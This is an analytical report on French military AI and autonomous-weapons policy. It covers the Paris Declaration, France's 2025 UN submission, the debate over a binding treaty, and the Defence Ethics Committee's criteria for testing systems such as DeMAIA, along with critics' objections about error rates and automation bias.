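French sources disagree about how many countries supported the declaration. France told the UN that 28 did, Pribetich counted 27 signatories, and Saintoul and colleagues wrote of about thirty countries besides France. None of them named the other countries. The counts may differ because a state joined late or because some leave out France. On any of these counts, the declaration attracted about half as many signatories as the main statement.

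How much the declaration restrains governments depends on the word "completely". Using the hypothetical munition that loses its radio link to jamming would not breach the promise, because a commander set its limits before launch. Saintoul and colleagues described the declaration as a promise never to use lethal autonomous weapons, but they wanted governments to make it more precise and act on it. They asked for real control mechanisms and for safeguards in the algorithms from the design stage.

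### What France told the UN in 2025

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly asked for states' views on military AI, with a focus on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons. France's reply, *Contribution FR rapport SGNU A/RES/79/239*, began with the benefits. The navy's acoustic analysts could use software to pick out the sounds that need their attention, and soldiers could talk to local people through an offline translation system. AI might also help forces tell combatants from civilians, estimate civilian harm and choose a less destructive weapon. Inspectors could use it to spot hidden missile launches or suspicious arms trading.

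France presented many of these as possibilities and gave no figures for what its systems had achieved. It warned of technical risks such as poisoned training data, which the Defence Ethics Committee had already listed, and also of an arms race and of armed groups using civilian technology for surprise attacks.

France wanted commanders to be able to vary the autonomy of some functions as the situation changed. It also thought that too much human control could cancel out the benefits of the technology. Roumégas told the Assemblée nationale that French doctrine was not clear enough about weapons whose autonomy changes with circumstances. His objection also matters for diplomacy, because other states cannot easily judge France's promise of human control without knowing how far a commander may reduce it.

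In the last part of its reply, France called for talks open to all states, with industry, researchers and civil society involved. It thought the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, could host them. It asked other states not to start these talks until the CCW expert group's mandate ended in 2026, and not to duplicate the group's work afterwards. This would protect the group's talks in Geneva from a rival forum, but it would also delay rules on other military AI until after the negotiation on autonomous weapons, the most difficult one.

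The new process would draw on REAIM and focus on applying existing law. France proposed guiding principles, exchanges of good practice and measures to build confidence between states, all of which governments would carry out themselves. It did not propose a treaty on military AI in general, and it warned that continually adding rules could hold back research.

### The dispute over a binding treaty

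Campaigners want much more than this. Human Rights Watch called for a global treaty in *Un traité mondial est nécessaire pour combattre la menace des armes autonomes* (2026), published four days before the Review Conference. Such a treaty would need the support of states such as France. The organisation warned that civilians would be dangerously exposed if governments did not act decisively. After the conference, Verity Coyle of its arms programme called the result disappointing. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations, said the watered-down mandate did not really open the way to a binding instrument.

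Some of the pressure comes from within France's own defence circles. The École de guerre économique, a Paris school of economic warfare, published *Cadre juridique ethique et normatif*, a report recommending that France work actively for a binding framework in the expert group rather than settle for declarations and non-binding principles.

It is hard to say whether France already supports a binding treaty. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but it is unclear whether France is one of the 98. Pribetich lists France with Austria, Belgium, Germany and Spain among the states that have supported the idea of a binding instrument. Vincent Ledoux, a deputy from President Macron's party, placed France in a middle group with Germany, the United Kingdom and Japan, between about twenty states that wanted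 an immediate ban and the United States, which considered existing law sufficient. Both descriptions could be right if France would accept a binding treaty but does not insist on one.

France has asked for decisions on military AI to be made by consensus so that the states that develop and use these systems take part. Its 2025 reply on military AI called their participation an "absolute necessity". The same reasoning favours the CCW, whose members include the United States, Russia and China. Ledoux feared that a more ambitious treaty would attract only states that were already convinced and leave them at a strategic disadvantage.

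Consensus also lets those powers block any rule they dislike, which weakens this argument. Aurélien Saintoul, the deputy behind the amendment on the Paris Declaration, told the Assemblée nationale that the CCW was ideal for states that only pretend to have good intentions and want to bog the talks down. The November outcome supports his view, since a majority for binding rules was not enough to secure them.

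France already belongs to two arms treaties that the United States, Russia and China have not joined, the conventions on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Governments negotiated both outside the CCW. Pribetich argued that treaties can change the behaviour of arms makers and armies even in countries that do not sign them. Laurent Mazaury, a centrist deputy, cited the mine ban as proof that treaties make a difference.

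Autonomous weapons are harder for inspectors to recognise than mines, because a software change might turn a supervised weapon into an autonomous one. Pribetich warned that states could build weapons just below a legal threshold and raise their autonomy quickly in wartime. This is a problem for any treaty that depends on a technical definition, including the two-tier treaty France prefers. He proposed judging weapons by whether human control is real and whether an identifiable person exercises it.

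Pribetich's resolution asks the EU to promote a binding treaty and form a common position. He told the foreign affairs commission that people must understand a weapon well enough, supervise it and be able to stop it before it uses lethal force. The jammed munition, which France could allow as a SALIA, would not meet these conditions. A treaty on his terms would therefore restrict France more than the one its government has proposed.

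*Amendement n° AE20* (Pribetich, 2026), which the commission adopted, narrowed the resolution by adding the word "lethal" to its title, so that it would not apply to non-lethal or support equipment. Deputies from the far-right Rassemblement national to the Greens said they would support the resolution, though Parmentier-Lecocq's group insisted on protecting weapons with partial autonomy under human control. Pribetich assured his colleagues that the resolution would indicate parliament's wishes to the government and leave the negotiating to diplomats.

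## How does France decide whether a military AI system can be trusted, and what do critics say?

France's approach is to test each system for a particular use, document how it works and leave the final judgement to a trained person. The Defence Ethics Committee set this out in a January 2025 opinion published by the Ministère des Armées. The committee did not say how often a system may fail and still pass. Critics of military AI argue that calling a system trustworthy means little without such a limit.

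### What the committee added in 2025

The 2021 opinion left out decision-support software, which makes up most of AMIAD's work, because software that highlights a vehicle or suggests a route does not fire anything itself. The new opinion covers military AI in general and sets out nine principles and 12 guidelines.

Four of the principles restate when France may use force and which laws apply. The other five concern research, military medicine, testing, human decisions and reporting to superiors. The guidelines are more practical, and their topics include legal review, data, cybersecurity, training, responsibility and feedback from operators.

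The committee listed 11 kinds of use. AMIAD showed systems that illustrate several of them at Eurosatory, an arms fair, in 2024. IA FPN warns flying instructors early when a student pilot is struggling. Rora identifies a spare part from a photograph, and another system looks for deepfakes aimed at the armed forces.

Some of the committee's headings describe AI doing more than advising, such as "targeting support, or even targeting". The committee also wrote that AI exists to inform decisions, and that only people may evaluate risks and accept or refuse them. It did not explain how software could do the targeting under that rule.

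### Three tests, for a defined use

Under principle 7, every system must have clearly defined uses, and the ministry must test, verify and approve it for each of them. It must repeat these checks as the system or its use changes. A detector that works well in open country in daylight has therefore not passed for a city at night. Within the defined use, the committee judges dependability by three criteria:

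- **Compliance:** the results match the objective the system was designed for, and its specifications meet the users' needs.
- **Transparency:** designers, commanders and operators can each find out how and why the system produced a result. They need documents on its purpose, methods, training and test data, and on who is responsible for what.
- **Robustness:** the system stays reliable and precise when something unexpected happens, such as an attack, misuse, a breakdown or data unlike those used in training. Testers should also check whether it can recover.

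Guideline 2 makes the requirements proportionate to the expected benefits and risks. In 2021 the Defence Ethics Committee had described a more precise method that considers a function's impact and level of supervision together. Functions with a potentially strong impact and little supervision need the most extensive qualification, the formal process of showing that a system meets its requirements.

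If Rora picks the wrong spare part, for example, a mechanic will probably notice and lose some time. A similar error could kill someone if a detector directs a gun and nobody checks each shot. The detector would therefore need far stricter tests, even if both programs used much the same image-recognition software.

The ministry's public figures do not always measure dependability. According to the Ministère des Armées, early feedback on Oreille d'or, which sorts sounds for the navy's acoustic analysts, showed a time saving of nearly 98%. That is a large benefit, but to judge the software's dependability, one would need to know how many important sounds it discards.

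### DeMAIA, a lookout for vehicle crews

The DeMAIA software helps crews keep watch from the Griffon, a French army vehicle. Six cameras send more images to the cockpit than a crew can easily follow. The software detects people and equipment up to three kilometres from the sensors, even at the edge of a forest, and draws a red rectangle around them. The crew can then watch them in real time.

The compliance test depends on what the army intends the rectangle to mean. According to the committee's description, DeMAIA finds people and equipment, not enemies specifically, so it could put a rectangle around either a farmer or a soldier. If crews began to treat the rectangle as a sign of a threat, they would be using DeMAIA outside its stated purpose, and the original tests would no longer be enough.

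Transparency is harder in a moving vehicle. A rectangle shows where the software found something but not why. The crew cannot read technical documents during a patrol, so they need to learn beforehand which objects DeMAIA confuses and in what conditions. Engineers and investigators need much more, including the training images and a record of known errors.

To test robustness, evaluators would have to try fog, smoke, mud on a lens, camouflage and unfamiliar vehicles. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that AI-powered weapons may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions. DeMAIA is not a weapon, but the same problem could affect its detections. The evaluators should also disconnect a camera and see whether the crew notices that part of the view is missing.

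Under the committee's scheme, DeMAIA seems to have a fairly high impact, because a detection may lead to shooting, but it also seems to be closely supervised, because the crew can look at the image. How well that supervision works depends partly on how many alerts are wrong, and the committee gave no error rates.

### An invented example: why most alerts can be wrong

The numbers in this example are invented and do not describe DeMAIA. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 objects, of which 10 are real threats. It catches 95% of the threats and wrongly flags 2% of the other 990 objects. On average, it flags 9.5 threats and 19.8 harmless objects, so only 32% of its alerts are correct, although it classifies 98% of all the objects correctly.

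The proportion changes greatly with the number of threats, even if the detector's error rates stay the same:

| Real threats among 1,000 objects | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 20 | 5% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| 100 | 95 | 18 | 84% |
| 500 | 475 | 10 | 98% |

This is a good reason to test for a defined use. The same detector would be right in almost every alert on a test range where half the objects are targets, but would mostly raise false alarms on a quiet patrol among civilians.

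That patrol relies mainly on human control to avoid mistakes. If the crew accepted every alert in the original example, they would treat about 20 harmless objects as threats, but rejecting nine in ten of those false alerts would leave only about two. They must also keep looking outside the rectangles, because the detector misses one threat in 20. Engineers could reduce false alerts by making the detector less sensitive, but it would then miss more threats.

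### The right to disagree, and guideline 6

The committee wants operators and commanders to keep the right to decide differently from the machine, based on their experience, their intuition or a discussion with their team. Their superiors must accept doubts about the machine's result as legitimate. A commander who has such doubts should verify the result "whenever possible".

This right is valuable, but using it may take courage. An officer who rejects a correct alert and loses soldiers will have to explain that decision, while one who follows a false alert can blame the software. The committee insists that people remain responsible in both cases, but it does not say how the forces should protect an officer whose reasonable doubt turns out to be wrong.

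Guideline 6 lets command adjust how far certain functions are automated to suit the circumstances. The committee was thinking of saturation attacks, enemy use of automated systems and high-intensity combat, when people may be too slow or overloaded. In the table, alerts are most often right when threats are common, which partly supports this reasoning. A ship facing a salvo of missiles over open sea has good grounds to automate its defences.

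But the calculation assumes that the error rates stay fixed, and smoke, jamming and decoys in intense combat could make them much worse. Such combat also leaves people less time to notice errors. In the AI Now Institute's *U.S. military is using AI to help plan Iran air attacks*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, called speed a cover for indiscriminate targeting because she considers the models so inaccurate. Her objection applies much more strongly to choosing targets on the ground, among civilians, than to stopping missiles.

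The committee could have reduced the danger by limiting commanders to levels of automation that the ministry has tested. Principle 7 seems to imply this limit, since acting without approval is a different use from giving advice, but guideline 6 does not state it. The deputy Roumégas was criticizing this part of French doctrine when he complained about variable autonomy.

Most outside criticism of "trustworthy" military AI is not specific to France. Khlaaf, who worked on safety in nuclear defence and aviation, has written much of it, mainly about the United States and Israel. Her arguments apply to France only where French practice is similar.

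### Is "trust" the right word?

Trusting a person usually means relying on their good faith as well as their competence. A machine has no good faith, so arguably it can be reliable but never trustworthy. Khlaaf makes a related objection in an interview with the American news programme Democracy Now!, *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* (2026). She says companies talk about AI as if it had a will of its own, which shifts blame from the people who build and deploy it. She cites companies that instructed models to carry out cyberattacks and then described them as acting autonomously.

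The Defence Ethics Committee shares much of this concern. In 2021 it warned that describing weapons in human terms is misleading, and it wanted removing such terms to become standard practice in defence. Yet guideline 20 of the same opinion is about developing "trustworthy technologies". In 2025 the committee wrote that software should offer reliable "instinctive solutions" to overloaded commanders, though it put the phrase in quotation marks.

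A defender of the word could reply that it is shorthand. The committee said in 2021 that confidence in a system rests on qualification, certification and the assurance that it does only what its designers intended. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, likewise treats trustworthiness as having technical foundations, which any responsible deployment requires.

This reply is reasonable, but the shorthand "trustworthy" leaves out what a soldier most needs to know, the system's limits. A description such as "qualified to detect vehicles in daylight" states such a limit. "Dependability", the committee's term in 2025, is better because it leads people to ask what the system is dependable for.

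### The ministry as its own examiner

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, urge governments to abandon "hollow" frameworks for responsible and trustworthy AI. They want society to decide how much risk it will accept, and engineers then to prove that a system stays below that limit. Their model is nuclear power, for which Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, recommended a limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

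Engineers already grade safety functions by how often they fail when needed. At the lowest of the four levels that Khlaaf and Myers West list, a function fails between 1% and 10% of the time, and at the highest between 0.001% and 0.01%. The invented detector misses 5% of threats, so it would reach only the lowest level if each miss counts as a failure. This comparison is rough and ignores false alarms, but it uses numerical limits, which the French criteria lack. Without them, two examiners could both apply the committee's "proportionate" requirements and disagree about whether a detector passes.

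Khlaaf and Myers West also object to secrecy. Companies hide how they developed their models and armies classify how they use them, so outsiders cannot check either. Familiar safety terms may lead officials to approve a system with only "a veneer of safety". They cite an American defence task force that assessed general capabilities instead of using established safety methods, and Israel's use of undertested targeting software in Gaza. The AI Now Institute's *Safety and War* calls it a conflict of interest when only the providers know how a system performed.

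Part of this criticism applies to France, although none of the evidence is about France. AMIAD checks some of its own products, the ministry conducts its own legal reviews, and the minister appoints the ethics committee. The committee published its criteria but no results from applying them.

The ministry can fairly reply that its soldiers depend on these systems, which gives it a strong reason to find faults, and that publishing the error rates would help enemies exploit them. AMIAD is also only one of several bodies involved, along with the procurement agency and the armed forces. However, the military's reliance on these systems gives it a stronger reason to prevent missed threats, which endanger soldiers, than false alarms, which endanger civilians. Independent examiners with security clearances could check for both kinds of error without publishing the details.

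The critics' demand for a fixed limit is also flawed, because whether an attack is lawful depends on its circumstances, which no single error rate can capture. Khlaaf and Myers West also reject human performance as a standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. Rejecting that comparison seems too strict for DeMAIA, since the realistic alternative is a tired crew watching six cameras unaided. A sensible test would compare the crew's results with and without the software and also look for errors that only the software makes.

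### Do operators really check?

People tend to accept a machine's recommendation without looking for other evidence, a habit known as automation bias. Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that operators under the pressure of war rubber-stamp what the software recommends. She therefore considers the line between decision support and autonomous weapons superficial in practice. If she is right, that is a problem for France, which relies on the human decision to keep software such as DeMAIA out of the category of lethal weapons.

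Khlaaf's main example comes from an Associated Press investigation into Israel's use of language models to translate intercepted Arabic. A model confused a word for "payment" with "payload", which put people on a target list. Someone caught the mistake, so the example shows that the software erred, but not that operators failed to check. Khlaaf argues that operators will miss other mistakes when they have less time. This is plausible, but one case can't show how often it would happen.

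According to the Defence Ethics Committee, the Red Cross has raised similar concerns, warning that as the human role shrinks, people become distant from the action, lose focus and find it hard to take over quickly. The committee had itself listed blind trust among the risks of SALIA.

In 2025 the committee mainly recommended training soldiers to recognise when an AI function is degraded or compromised, and to keep the skills to fight without it. It also asked for studies of how people use these systems in real operating conditions. These measures are sensible, but the committee offered no evidence that they overcome automation bias. The army could test this by inserting false alerts into exercises and counting how many the crews reject.

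It would also need good records from operations. In Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike* (2026), a US military spokesperson said US forces had "no way of knowing" whether they had used AI in specific airstrikes. An army in that position cannot tell whether its operators deferred to the software. The French committee wants France's forces to identify errors and record their type and context, but this would help only if they also record when they used AI.

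Khlaaf thinks too much attention to human oversight can hide the more basic problem of inaccurate software. The invented example partly supports her. Better checking reduces the harm from the 20 false alerts, but a more accurate detector would produce fewer of them.

### Commercial models and targeting

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are the hardest to square with the rule that a system must have a defined use. Khlaaf and Myers West compare them with aircraft. Aviation regulators approve a particular design against particular requirements, not a "generic" vehicle. By the same reasoning, a model's success at puzzles does not show that it can identify targets.

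Security is another problem. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that commercial models give adversaries more ways to attack military systems. Outsiders can extract training data or copy a model's behaviour just by studying its answers. Khlaaf et al. conclude that armies may have to keep their systems separate from commercial models. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, adds that decision-support systems already rely partly on commercial models that may not have been tested enough.

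Khlaaf's accuracy figures are less convincing. She has said that generative models are often right only about 50% of the time, and she gave Democracy Now! a range of 30% to 60%. She didn't name a model or task in either case, and models have improved greatly since 2024. The argument from certification does not depend on her figures, because even a very capable model could misidentify vehicles in conditions that nobody has tested.

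French policy addresses some of these objections. Guideline 3 calls for training and testing on data that the forces control and that suit the military use as far as possible. The agreement with Mistral reduces dependence on foreign suppliers. The Ministère des Armées also announced a supercomputer at Suresnes, near Paris, to process secret data under French control.

These measures deal better with espionage and foreign dependence than with accuracy. A French model can misread an image or a message just as an American one can, and running it on a secure computer does not make it more accurate. If AMIAD adapted a general-purpose model to suggest targets, principle 7 would require the ministry to test it for that task, however well it had performed on others.
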